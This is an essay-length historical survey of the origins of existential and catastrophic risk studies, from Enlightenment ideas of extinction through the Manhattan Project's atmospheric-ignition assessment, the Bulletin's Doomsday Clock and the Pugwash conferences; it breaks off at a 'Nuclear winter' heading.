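# The Secular Scholarly Origins of the Study of Existential and Catastrophic Risk

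## The claim about secular origins and the terms it uses

Existential risk studies is a research field about events that could end the human species or permanently ruin its prospects. In 2012 the philosopher Huw Price, the cosmologist Martin Rees and the programmer Jaan Tallinn founded one of the field's best-known institutes, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge. Price held the university's Bertrand Russell chair. Rees was Astronomer Royal and a former president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science. Tallinn had co-founded the internet telephone company Skype. The centre's work focused mainly on technology that people had built or might soon build.

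Histories of the field usually say it began when secular scholars, chiefly philosophers, cosmologists and computer scientists, came to think that technology could destroy humanity as well as help it, and began to study how it might do so. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, date the field to 2002 and distinguish its subject from religious stories about the end of the world. Moynihan (2020), in *Existential risk and human extinction*, places the deeper break in the Enlightenment, when scientific forecasting began to displace religious prophecy. Beard has worked at the Cambridge centre and Moynihan at its former Oxford counterpart, so these are partly insiders' accounts of their own field. They may still be right, but "secular" can describe an argument, an institute or a person, and whether anyone "started" the field depends on what the field is about.

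### Existential risk and global catastrophic risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Yale, gave the field its central term. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom reached this wording by sorting risks by scope and intensity. Scope is the number of people at risk: one person, a local group or all of humankind. Intensity is how badly the event would affect them, and it is either endurable, meaning the victims can recover or cope, or terminal. A stolen car is personal and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and an existential risk is global and terminal.

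Extinction is the most obvious way to meet this definition, but not the only one. Beard and Torres give the example of a civilisation that collapses so far that it can never recover culturally, economically or technologically. People would still be alive, but humanity would have lost most of its potential.

"Global catastrophic risk" is a looser term. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) used it for a risk that might inflict "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". An influenza pandemic that killed 10 million people or cost $10 trillion would qualify, even if some region escaped it, but an earthquake that killed 10,000 people or cost $10 billion would not. They left the boundary between those points vague and saw no need yet for a precise one.

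Such a pandemic would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one, since humanity has survived several disasters of that size. Bostrom considered an all-out nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union an existential risk, because its effects might have lasted long enough to count as terminal for the whole species. He held that a smaller nuclear exchange, such as one between India and Pakistan, would not be an existential risk, though it might be terminal for the cities attacked. In the 2008 scheme, existential risks are the most severe subset of global catastrophic risks.

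Neither definition is generally accepted. Sundaram and Mani (2025) found several versions in use in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for two international bodies concerned with disasters and science. Many researchers now reserve "global catastrophe" for the loss of at least a tenth of the world's population, and some have proposed a quarter. On the highest estimate, the influenza of 1918 killed 100 million people, about 5.4% of those then alive, so it counts as a global catastrophe under the 2008 standard but not under the 10% rule. In the review, Sundaram and Mani define an existential catastrophe as extinction or a worldwide collapse from which society cannot recover.

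Schuster and Woods (2021), in *Endgame Philosophy*, object that Bostrom's threshold for existential risk is needlessly high and so puts mass suffering on a planetary scale in a lesser category. The threshold also affects who counts as a founder of the field. Few people before 2002 were studying permanent losses to the whole species as a subject in itself, so requiring such a loss makes the list of founders short. A threshold of ten million deaths would add people who studied plague, famine and war long before the subject had a name.

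Both definitions also depend on what people know at the time. Bostrom counts the first atomic bomb test as the first man-made existential risk because some of those involved feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but for Bostrom a risk exists whenever the best available judgement gives a disaster some probability. Bostrom left "various religious doomsday scenarios" off the list of likely causes of extinction because they seemed too improbable, as did solar flares and supernovae. The definition does not rule out a divine cause, but it does require an adverse outcome, and a believer would hardly describe the fulfilment of God's plan as adverse.

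### Apocalypse and extinction

An apocalypse, in religious tradition, is an end of the world that reveals or completes a divine moral order. Naturalistic extinction is the end of humanity by natural or human causes, with no afterlife, judgement or renewal to follow. In the Mesopotamian flood story, perhaps the oldest story on record, nearly everyone drowns, but a few people live to begin again. Beard and Torres hold that in religious speculation about the end, humanity invariably continues on Earth, in an afterlife or through an eternal cycle of rebirth. That is a strong claim to make about every culture in history, though the contrast would survive an exception or two. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) writes that to end the species, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across all the environments where people live, leave the survivors unable to feed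 themselves or reproduce, and outpace any human response. Biologists, demographers and engineers could in principle assess each of these conditions. People who expect the world to end soon may also think extinction impossible. An essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) cites a Pew poll in which 83% of people in Afghanistan and 72% in Iraq expected the Mahdi, the messianic figure of the Muslim end times, to appear in their lifetimes. Torres (2017) reports a 2009 survey by Bruce Tonn of the University of Tennessee, who found that Christians overwhelmingly did not believe that humans would become extinct.

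### What "secular" can mean

An idea is secular if it rests on no religious premise or authority. An institution is secular if no religious body sponsors it, and a person is secular if they hold no religious beliefs. These three senses can apply separately, but people often confuse them because they seem to coincide in cases like the Cambridge centre.

One example is the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, the Vatican's scientific academy. *Cutting Edge*, a column in the Catholic magazine *Faith*, introduced the academy's new president, the Nobel laureate Werner Arber, as the first Protestant in the post. Arber told an interviewer that science had not been able to prove whether God exists and that, as a scientist, he saw no original will to create human beings. These ideas are secular, even though the Pope sponsors the academy and Arber belongs to a church.

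Durham University is the reverse case, a secular institution that has produced work on existential risk from Christian premises. In *Motivation from Joseph Ratzinger’s Eschatological Realism for Protecting Humanity’s Future*, Wygnanski (2024), writing from Durham's theology department, looks to the future Pope Benedict XVI's teaching about the last things for a motive to reduce existential risk. A Catholic priest who had trained in electronic engineering wrote *A Theologian’s Response to Anthropogenic Existential Risk* while taking a doctorate in theology there.

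Rees is an example of someone who takes part in a religious institution and hears religious ideas without being religious. When he won the Templeton Prize in 2011, a £1 million award and one of the world's leading religion prizes, the Associated Press (2011) noted that he professed no religious belief. According to Scientific American's *Prize in the sky*, he calls himself an "unbelieving Anglican" and goes to church out of loyalty to his tribe.

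A work that is secular in one sense may therefore not be secular in another. In *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, Riedener (2021) takes a definition of existential risk from Bostrom and considers the subject from within the tradition of Thomas Aquinas. The Global Priorities Institute, a secular research institute at Oxford, published the paper. A philosopher can work out what follows from Aquinas's premises without accepting them, so readers cannot infer Riedener's own beliefs from the argument or the publisher.

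Personal unbelief is also the least informative of the three for the history of the field. Physics Today's *Thoughts on this year's Templeton Prize* describes most physicists and astronomers of Rees's eminence as atheists or agnostics. If that is right, any project that recruits eminent cosmologists will recruit mostly unbelievers, whatever it studies. To show that unbelief had something to do with the subject, one would need evidence that it was more common among these scholars than among their departmental colleagues.

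### Four statements that evidence could contradict

The origin claim breaks down into four statements:

1. The founding ideas were naturalistic.
2. The institutions that developed them were academic.
3. The founders came mainly from philosophy, cosmology and computer science.
4. The founders shared a view of technology as double-edged, able to help humanity and to destroy it.

The claim depends mostly on its statement about ideas. That statement would be false if a founding argument failed without a religious premise, such as a revealed date for the end of the world or trust in providence, the belief that God guides and protects the course of history. Religious vocabulary is much weaker evidence against it. Bostrom wrote of "nuclear Armageddon", and Rees used the same biblical word for the Cold War in a foreword to Bostrom and Cirkovic's book, but either could have written "nuclear war" without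 changing the argument. If an earlier religious thinker had worked out the same concept, the ideas would still be naturalistic, but secular scholars could not claim to have started the field. The secularisation thesis, that a modern idea of this sort is a religious idea restated without God, is harder to test because it concerns the shape of a story, and a list of premises cannot refute it. Scholars in the field knew of the resemblance early. Bostrom and Cirkovic included a chapter by James Hughes on millennial thinking, the expectation of a final transformation of the world, and on how it can distort judgements about future technology.

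Universities housed much of the early work. Bostrom wrote the 2002 paper in a philosophy department, and the two centres that Sundaram and Mani name as the field's main drivers were at Oxford and Cambridge. Evidence that churches sponsored early work would count against the claim that the field's origins were secular. The claim that they were academic could fail if much of the work took place outside universities, and there is some sign that it did. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded a separate institute to work on machine intelligence, and Sundaram and Mani observe that much of the field's output circulates as reports, shared documents and forum posts that a search of academic databases would miss. Such work may be secular without being academic, so the two terms need separate tests.

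The statement about disciplines seems the easiest to challenge. Among the scientists who raised the alarm before 2002, Beard and Torres include the geneticist Hermann Muller, who discovered that radiation causes mutations, the marine biologist Rachel Carson, the ecologists Paul and Anne Ehrlich and the atmospheric scientist Richard Turco. The staff whom The New Republic's *Apocalypse Soon* found at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute included biologists, economists and mathematicians as well as philosophers, physicists and computer scientists. The 2008 volume drew on 25 experts, among them the judge Richard Posner and the virologist Edwin Kilbourne. A defender can reply that most of these people studied one danger each, and that the field began when somebody treated all such dangers as a single class. Bostrom, who trained in both philosophy and computer science, fits that reply well, but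 Isaac Asimov, a professor of biochemistry and science fiction writer, is a counterexample. In 1979 he published what Beard and Torres call the first book-length non-fiction treatment of possible existential catastrophes. A few more cases like his would refute the statement, and counting them requires deciding which works founded the field before checking their authors' degrees.

The early texts agree closely about technology. In his foreword, Rees is optimistic that new technologies could raise living standards in poor countries and use less energy, but he warns that they will also bring threats as grave as the bomb. Bostrom wrote of both unprecedented opportunities and unprecedented risks, and thought that, apart from asteroids and comets, there had probably been no significant existential risk before the middle of the twentieth century. Founders who saw technology only as a menace, or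 who cared mainly about volcanoes and comets, would be evidence against a shared view. But even if the founders did share this view, it may not be distinctively secular. *Pope Francis, the Encyclical Laudato Si, Ethics, and Existential Risk* (Green, 2015) draws the same two conclusions from a papal letter on the environment, that science and technology have greatly benefited humankind and that they have now made global catastrophe a serious threat. Green, a Catholic ethicist, adds that the Church has a duty to protect humanity from the danger. If believers held this view as readily as unbelievers did, it would not help to explain why it was secular scholars who built a field on it.

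## How human extinction became thinkable without God, 1750 to 1945

People have always known that families, cities and nations can die, but the idea that the human species could die out for good is much more recent. Historians date it to between 1750 and the 1850s, and they disagree about whether science or the decline of Christian belief did more to bring it about. The answer matters to the claim that the study of existential risk has secular origins, because an idea that people could hold only after giving up religion would be secular in a stronger sense than one that simply leaves God out.

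### Why extinction seemed impossible

The oldest obstacle to the idea of human extinction was the belief that whatever can exist will exist, which did not depend on God. The historian of ideas Arthur Lovejoy named it the principle of plenitude in 1936. Thomas Moynihan described three strengths of the principle to the interviewer Rob Wiblin. In the weakest form, whatever can happen will happen. In a stronger form it will happen reliably and repeatedly, and in the strongest everything possible is happening now and always will be. The weakest form allows extinction, since humans have already existed once, but the stronger forms rule it out, because if whatever is possible keeps recurring, humans will return after any disaster.

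The Greek philosopher Xenophanes, born around 570 BC, knew of marine fossils on Malta and Paros and inferred that the Earth alternates between wet and dry phases. He thought that everyone drowns in each wet phase and that people return in the next dry one. In Salon's *We're all gonna die!* (2023), Émile Torres calls this extinction in the "weak" sense, as opposed to the "strong" sense in which a species never returns. The Roman poet Lucretius, who held that the gods take no part in running the world, also wrote of humankind perishing and of time making up for every loss.

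A second obstacle was the belief in a moral cosmos, in which goodness was built into the universe and its total amount could never fall. This belief survived the new astronomy of the seventeenth century. According to *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* (Moynihan, 2020), educated people came to accept that suns and planets could perish, but assumed that others full of humanlike beings would replace them. Even Immanuel Kant was ready to bet everything he owned that at least one of the visible planets had inhabitants, according to Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*. On this view, the death of everyone on Earth would be a local misfortune.

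Providence was the specifically religious obstacle to imagining extinction. Torres gives two reasons why Christians could not conceive of it: every person has an immortal soul, and God's plan for the final judgement needs people in it. The first reason is weaker than the second, because immortal souls could exist in heaven with nobody left on Earth. Around 1300, theologians such as William of Ockham did imagine a possible world without human minds, but as a logical exercise, and they believed that God would never make such a world.

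### Fossils, evolution, arithmetic and heat

In the 1680s the English scientists Robert Hooke and Edmond Halley proposed that cataclysms had wiped out whole species. Halley thought the shock of a comet might have destroyed every living thing. But both assumed that humanity had come back after earlier disasters, as Moynihan recounts on the blog of the *Journal of the History of Ideas*. In 1750 the French surgeon Claude-Nicolas Le Cat published a similar theory but left it unclear whether people would return after the next disaster. When a shocked reviewer demanded an answer, Le Cat replied that there were enough buried animals and men to interest "the new inhabitants of the new world, if there be any".

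Naturalists who disliked the idea of extinct species could suppose that the animals still lived in some unexplored region. In the 1790s, the French zoologist Georges Cuvier made this much harder to believe. He showed that elephant-like bones from Siberia and North America belonged to mammoths and mastodons, which were too large to overlook easily. By 1800 he had identified 23 extinct species.

Cuvier had proved that species disappear, but not that the loss is permanent, and belief in plenitude persisted for decades after his discovery. In the 1830s the geologist Charles Lyell still thought that the iguanodon might reappear in the woods under the right conditions. A few years later the theologian Edward Nares wrote in a treatise on geology and scripture, "Here then is no extinction for us".

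People could also accept that mammoths had died out and still deny that humans could. Beard and Torres point out that most scientists before Charles Darwin thought humans were different in kind from the rest of nature. Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) put humans on the same footing as other animals. Lyell, by then a close friend of Darwin, had already written in his private notebooks of the late 1850s that the law of extinction must be "the same for Man & Animals", though he expected more intelligent beings to take our place.

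Darwin's effect on fears of extinction is less clear. Harper (2021), in *Elites Against Extinction*, argues that Darwin made extinction boring, because if species die out through small changes over long periods, people can see the danger coming and plan against it. Moynihan thinks early evolutionary theory made people more confident of progress, so that they feared degeneration more than extinction. Eugenics, the movement to improve humanity by controlling who has children, combined the fear of degeneration with the belief that people could plan against extinction. The biologist Julian Huxley warned in a 1936 lecture that without it "Humanity will gradually destroy itself". In *Daedalus* (1923), J. B. S. Haldane imagined artificial wombs rescuing civilisation from the fertility of its "less desirable" members, and Bertrand Russell published a gloomy reply the next year. Harper complains that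 Moynihan's book *X-Risk* never uses the word "eugenics". The omission does not change when the idea of human extinction arose, but it makes the idea's history look better than it was, because some of the first people to treat human survival as a practical problem for science also wanted to decide which humans should reproduce.

Demography, the study of populations, let writers treat humanity as a single number that could fall to zero. In 1721 the French philosopher Montesquieu wrote of the human species dying out through infertility. In 1844 the Russian prince Vladimir Odoevsky, responding to Thomas Malthus's theory of overpopulation, imagined a crowded and exhausted humanity blowing itself up. Moynihan considers this the first speculation about omnicide, the extinction of humanity by its own actions.

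Probability theory made it possible to discuss events without precedent. The odds of a dice throw can be estimated from repeated trials, which is impossible for human extinction. Thomas Bayes, a Presbyterian minister, supplied rules for reasoning about the chance of an event before any trials, in a work published in 1763. Ten years later the astronomer Joseph Lalande calculated the likelihood that a comet would hit the Earth. Pierre-Simon Laplace added in 1796 that the risk is low in any short period but accumulates. If the chance in one year is *p*, the chance of at least one collision in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an invented figure of one in a million per year, the chance is about one in 10,000 over a century and 63% over a million years. Even so, Laplace expected civilisation to rise again after a collision.

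The second law of thermodynamics, which physicists worked out in the early 1850s, made it much harder to believe that life could start again after extinction. The law implies that usable energy in an isolated system runs down irreversibly. Applied to the Sun, this means a frozen Earth. Applied to the universe, it means heat death, a uniform state in which nothing more can happen. In 1870 the American geologist Alexander Winchell described the last man gazing on the frozen planet as the suns piled together, cold and lifeless. Unlike a comet impact, the death of the Sun seemed certain. But scientists put the end tens of millions of years away, so heat death gave people a reason to believe in extinction but hardly any reason to do something about it.

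### Byron, Shelley and Wells

Writers imagined the end of humanity before the development of thermodynamics. In 1811 the poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge imagined a comet-scorched planet "still rolling on" with its cities empty, in a notebook entry quoted in The Conversation's *The end of the world*. The first novel about a last man was religious. Redford (2014) traces the theme to *Le Dernier Homme* (1805) by Jean-Baptiste Cousin de Grainville, in which humanity loses the ability to reproduce until one fertile couple remains. The man, Omegarus, has a vision of the degenerate race he would father, realises that God intends humanity to die out, and leaves the woman.

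Lord Byron wrote "Darkness" in the summer of 1816. Mount Tambora, in what is now Indonesia, had erupted the year before and dimmed the skies of Europe. In the poem, the Sun goes out. People burn palaces and huts for light, then forests, and then they begin to starve. War breaks out, and the survivors eat one another. The last two inhabitants of a great city meet beside the embers of an altar heaped with holy things to burn. They blow the embers into a small flame, see each other's faces and die of the sight.

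Nearly everything in this sequence is naturalistic. People die of cold and hunger, their prayers for light go unanswered, and no judgement separates the good from the wicked. The exception is the first step, since Byron never explains why the Sun goes out and presents the whole thing as a dream. He also kept the older idea that the world is destroyed in recurring cycles. In a remark that Beard and Torres quote, he anticipated planetary defence by wondering whether people might one day use steam power to hurl mountains at a comet coming to destroy the globe "as it often has been and will be destroyed".

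In Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* (1826), a disease kills almost everyone. The plague spreads across the world in the twenty-first century and empties Britain. A small band of survivors travels through Europe until only three are left, and an accident then leaves Lionel Verney alone. Moynihan calls the novel the first proper depiction of an existential catastrophe in which the rest of nature carries on. In an apocalypse, the world would end along with humanity.

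Shelley's *The Last Man* is less secular than its plot suggests. It ends with Verney sailing along empty coasts under the gaze of angels, the spirits of the dead and "the ever-open eye of the Supreme". This language is a reason not to call the book plainly atheistic, though a reader could take it as irony or ordinary poetic language. The book had little early influence. Redford reports that one reviewer called it the product of a "diseased imagination" and that it became popular only after scholars rediscovered it in the 1960s.

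By the end of the century, writers no longer needed fiction to present the idea. In *The Extinction Of Man*, an essay in an 1897 collection, H. G. Wells argued from the fossil record. Other animals had dominated land or sea and then vanished. He claimed that a dominant species' own descendants had never succeeded it, and that some obscure group usually took over. Wells saw no scientific reason to exempt humans, and he offered four candidates to replace or destroy them: giant land-going crabs, octopuses that learn to hunt bathers, the migratory ants of Central Africa, and a new disease that kills "the entire hundred" per cent of its victims.

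Wells's octopuses are mostly a joke, but his underlying argument is serious. He treats humanity as one more dominant species and asks what usually happens to such species. He overstates the case when he claims that every one of them fell just after its power peaked. The essay is naturalistic throughout, and Wells treats human conceit as the obstacle to accepting his argument, without bothering to argue against God.

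### Moynihan and Torres on what changed

Moynihan dates the idea of human extinction to the eighteenth century. He credits much of it to the new sciences of the Earth, population and risk, but says they were not enough, because people who believed in plenitude could accept any number of catastrophes and still expect humanity to return. He finds the missing philosophical step fully worked out in Kant, for whom values are rules that reasoning beings choose to bind themselves by. Values do not exist in nature independently of such beings, so they would disappear if all those beings did, and nothing guarantees their return. Once people understood this, they had a reason to forecast their own extinction and try to prevent it. Moynihan sharply distinguished this idea from religious apocalypse, though he later doubted that the two were so separate.

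In *Human Extinction*, Torres (2024) dates the idea of permanent human extinction to the nineteenth century and gives two causes. Christianity lost influence among the educated classes, which made extinction conceivable, and at about the same time the second law of thermodynamics provided the first credible explanation of how it could happen. Earlier writers had imagined comets, floods and plagues, but in Torres's view there was little evidence for these scenarios and few people took them seriously.

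The two accounts overlap. Moynihan also thinks the universe had to lose its sacred character first, and Torres does not deny that science mattered. They disagree about the dates and about whether losing one's faith was enough to make human extinction thinkable.

In the 1770s, the French philosopher Baron d'Holbach wrote, in Moynihan's summary, that if the Earth were destroyed our species would irreversibly disappear with it. This is extinction in the strong sense, decades before Torres says the idea appeared. But d'Holbach was an outspoken atheist, so although the passage contradicts Torres's date, it fits Torres's explanation rather well. A devout Christian who predicted permanent extinction by natural causes before 1800 would be much better evidence against that explanation.

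The naturalist Georges Buffon's work poses a similar problem for the claim about credible threats. In 1778 he used experiments to calculate how long the Earth would stay habitable and concluded that it would eventually become permanently uninhabitable. He had described a quantified physical mechanism some seventy years before the second law of thermodynamics. Torres could reply that few people believed him. Letters, reviews and textbooks from the following decades would show whether that is true, and studying them would do more to settle the question than another search for the earliest quotation.

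Other cases support Moynihan. Lucretius denied that gods run the world but still expected everything lost to be replaced. The historian Lisa Vox notes in *Secular vs. Scientific Apocalypticism* that until the late nineteenth century atheists and deists tended to believe in an eternal universe. So giving up Christianity was not enough to make people think that humanity could end; they also had to stop assuming that nature replaces what it destroys.

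Kant fits Moynihan's account awkwardly, because he made his bet on inhabited planets in the *Critique of Pure Reason*, the book that is supposed to have undone such assumptions. Wells made a complete case for extinction from fossils without mentioning the source of value. Moynihan's philosophical step seems to explain why people came to regard extinction as a uniquely terrible loss better than it explains how they came to think it possible.

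On this evidence, Moynihan dates the first statements of the idea more accurately, and Torres better explains why it spread. It spread unevenly, and Wells complained in the 1897 essay that every reviewer in London would call human extinction an impossible theme for a tale.

### Believers who used the same science

Both explanations account less well for people who accepted the new science and kept their belief in God. During the "last man" craze of the 1820s, religious and secular accounts of humanity's end sold in the same market. In Thomas Campbell's evangelical poem of 1823, the last man watches the end contentedly, sure of his place in heaven. Campbell accused Byron of stealing the idea from him.

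Vox finds no equivalent genre in the United States, where writers with similar interests kept the supernatural. Her example is Edgar Allan Poe's 1839 story "The Conversation of Eiros and Charmion", in which a comet strips the nitrogen from the air and sets the planet on fire. The story gives the fire a natural cause, though the chemistry is wrong, and the two characters who discuss it are spirits in the afterlife. Torres lists the story among the early speculations that had little or no evidence behind them.

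According to Vox's history, a distinctly scientific version of the end of the world came later, out of Darwinism and anxiety about technology. In Edward Bulwer-Lytton's novel *The Coming Race* (1871), which may have been satire, another species threatens to displace humanity. In *The Last Days of the Republic* (1880), the Arizona newspaper editor Pierton Dooner used Darwinian ideas to justify a racist fear that Chinese immigrants would destroy the United States. The threat in both books had no divine cause, but Christian prophecy continued alongside them, and its writers began to work new science and technology into their accounts of the end.

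Religious people also contributed to the practical side. In the 1890s the Orthodox Christian philosopher Nikolai Fedorov and the rocket theorist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky made what Moynihan describes as the first calls to leave Earth to escape extinction. Torres treats the second law of thermodynamics as half the reason people came to believe in a godless end, but Vox reports that some Victorians resisted the law for the opposite reason. A universe that runs down cannot be eternal, and they feared that this would help the Christian case for a creation and a final destruction.

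## Scientists warn about their own discoveries, 1942 to 1990

Before the 1940s, the people who wrote about human extinction had no means of causing it. The physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, were the first to ask whether their own work might cause it. Over the next half-century, other scientists warned about fallout, smoke, pesticides and economic growth. They argued from physics, chemistry and biology, without religious premises. Few of them were philosophers, cosmologists or computer scientists.

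### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In the summer of 1942, J. Robert Oppenheimer gathered a small group of physicists at Berkeley to work out how an atomic bomb might behave. One of them, Edward Teller, noticed that an atomic explosion would make the air around it hotter than anything previously known on Earth. At high enough temperatures, light atomic nuclei fuse and release energy, as they do in the Sun. If nitrogen nuclei in the heated air fused and released enough energy to make nuclei in the surrounding air fuse too, the reaction could spread around the planet. The hydrogen in seawater raised a similar worry.

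Oppenheimer took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton, who was on holiday in Michigan. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2022), quotes Compton's recollection that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. But Hans Bethe, who led the project's theorists, found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation. According to Nautilus, he told an interviewer in 1982 that he had not believed it "from the first minute". *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) explains that the physicists still could not call ignition impossible when they tested the first bomb in July 1945, because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. When James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, saw the flash, he thought for an instant that the atmosphere had ignited.

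The argument survives in a secret report that Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote in 1946 at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory. They treated ignition as a matter of energy gained and energy lost. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, they can break up into a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), releasing up to 17.7 million electronvolts. The alpha particle collides with nearby nuclei and keeps them hot. Some of the energy passes to electrons, however, and these radiate it away as X-rays. Because air is transparent to the X-rays, that energy escapes and does nothing to keep the reaction going. The three physicists compared the two rates in what they called the safety factor:

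safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy production

A reaction can spread only if this number falls below 1. Where the physicists lacked data, they chose values that exaggerated the danger. In one version of the calculation, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei fuse as easily at low energies as at high ones, ignoring the electrical repulsion that keeps most of them apart. Even with this assumption, the number stayed above 1 at every temperature, though it fell as the temperature rose. A bomb that heated a much larger volume of air would not help the reaction spread, because the X-rays would then collide with hot electrons on their way out and carry off even more energy.

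Even so, they concluded only that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, and they wanted further work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. They also warned that a reaction which died out within a few hundred metres might still contaminate the whole world. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge in Tennessee used a purpose-built accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen fuses, and found that it fuses less readily than the 1946 report had assumed. They were not told why the measurement was needed. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory in California, calculated that igniting the oceans would take about twenty times as much deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen, as seawater contains, and a bomb of 20 million megatons, compared with 50 megatons for the largest bomb ever exploded.

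Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, calls ignition the first catastrophe mechanism that anyone seriously considered. Astronomers had calculated the odds of a comet strike in the eighteenth century, but they could not have prevented one, whereas the physicists could have cancelled the test. The 1946 report was an early and fairly complete technical assessment of an extinction risk. It described a mechanism, worked out the condition that mechanism would have to meet, leaned towards pessimism and noted where the argument was weak.

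They gave no probability. The figure people often repeat comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million. Bethe told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up and that it was "far, far too large". Nautilus questions how much of Buck's interview took place. Kent thinks Compton probably did give the figure, because Compton never corrected the article, and takes it as Compton's honest view of an acceptable risk. With roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a chance of three in a million amounts to an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, not counting the generations that would never be born.

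Ord objects instead that wartime secrecy kept outside scientists from checking the work, and that the people who did check it wanted the bomb. He compares the work with Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear test at Bikini Atoll in 1954. The designers expected a yield of 5 megatons and got about three times as much, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute nothing. The comparison is a little unfair, because the scientists who calculated the ignition risk deliberately chose pessimistic assumptions, while the Bravo team was trying to predict the most likely yield. But Bravo does show that experts with more time and better data could still leave out a reaction that mattered.

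### The Bulletin and its clock

The Manhattan Project's scientists warned the public about war, but the public heard nothing about ignition at the time. In June 1945 a group at the University of Chicago helped produce the Franck report, which argued against a surprise nuclear attack on Japan and predicted a costly arms race. Members of the same circle then founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, whose first issue came out four months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. According to *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023), the Federation of Atomic Scientists lobbied politicians in Washington, while the *Bulletin* stayed in Chicago to educate the public. The *Bulletin*'s founders thought public pressure would make politicians act responsibly.

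In 1947 the artist Martyl Langsdorf, who was married to a Manhattan Project scientist, drew a clock for the cover of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists with its hands at seven minutes to midnight. The editor first moved the hands in 1949, to three minutes, after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. They stood at two minutes in 1953, after both superpowers had tested thermonuclear weapons, and at seventeen in 1991, their furthest from midnight so far.

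The Science and Security Board now sets the Doomsday Clock every year, in consultation with a board of sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates. On 27 January 2026 it moved the hands to 85 seconds to midnight, four seconds closer than the year before and the closest ever. *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) lists the reasons, including three conflicts involving nuclear powers, record levels of carbon dioxide, the possible creation of "mirror" bacteria that could evade natural defences, and the military use of artificial intelligence. The time is a judgement and does not correspond to any probability. It is also hard to compare with the two minutes to midnight of 1953, when the Bulletin was concerned only with nuclear weapons.

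The Bulletin describes midnight on the clock as "the imagery of apocalypse", but the clock's makers borrowed only the image and think people can turn the hands back.

### The Russell-Einstein Manifesto and Pugwash

Fallout from the Castle Bravo test fell on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and people began to ask how far such dust could travel. The philosopher Bertrand Russell took up the question in "Man's Peril", a BBC radio talk on 23 December 1954. McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* traces the idea of an authoritative scientific statement on nuclear war to this broadcast. Russell launched the statement in London in July 1955.

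Eleven people signed *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955). All but Russell were scientists, mostly physicists, though they included the chemist Linus Pauling and the geneticist Hermann Muller. The physicist Percy Bridgman, who also signed, had worried in 1946 that an underwater bomb test might ignite the sea. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he thought an outsider would find the case for taking even the slightest risk of such a disaster weak, and he feared that the public might turn against science altogether.

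The signatories begin by saying that they speak "not as members of this or that nation, continent or creed" but as human beings. "Creed" may well mean political as much as religious belief, since the next sentences are about communism and its opponents. The National WWII Museum's *Standing against "Universal Death"* takes the appeal to cover both. The signatories ask readers to set aside their political feelings and think of themselves "only as members of a biological species which has had a remarkable history". They want to prevent war because a species would disappear, and they do not appeal to God or scripture to explain why that would be bad. At the end they promise "a new Paradise" if people can forget their quarrels, but their argument does not depend on this religious phrase.

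This kind of secularity is inclusive. The signatories asked believers to set their creed aside for the argument, not to give it up. Few people in 1955 would have had to change their views about God to agree. Churches were making their own statements about nuclear war at the time.

The manifesto also draws a distinction between recoverable catastrophe and human extinction that later became central to existential risk studies. The signatories wrote that the world might recover within a few centuries if a war killed everyone in London, New York and Moscow, but that fallout from many hydrogen bombs might end the human race. They acknowledged that no one knew how widely the fallout would spread, and that the experts they cited thought universal death possible but would not call it certain. They did not extend the distinction to dangers other than war.

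They did call for a conference of scientists, and Russell's allies planned one in New Delhi for December 1956, but the Suez crisis forced them to cancel it. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American industrialist, had offered in 1955 to pay for a meeting in his birthplace, the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, and Russell now accepted. Twenty-two scientists attended in July 1957, according to British Pugwash's *What is Pugwash?*. The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs have continued since. Beard and Bronson credit them with vital background work for the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. That is hard to verify, since the participants met in private and governments had their own reasons to sign, but the Nobel committee gave Pugwash and its co-founder Joseph Rotblat the Peace Prize in 1995.

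Eaton, who paid for the first international meeting of scientists on nuclear danger, had become a leading funder of the American Humanist Association, which promotes ethics without religion, in the mid-1950s. He had already begun holding conferences of scholars at his house in Pugwash. Julian Huxley, the biologist who had warned that humanity would destroy itself without eugenics, attended one in 1955. Eaton did not want only secular leaders, however, and later called on preachers as well as scholars to provide new leadership. The scientists who ran the Pugwash conferences wanted to limit them to scientists, and they found Eaton's attacks on American foreign policy embarrassing. They had largely pushed him out by the early 1960s.

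### Nuclear winter

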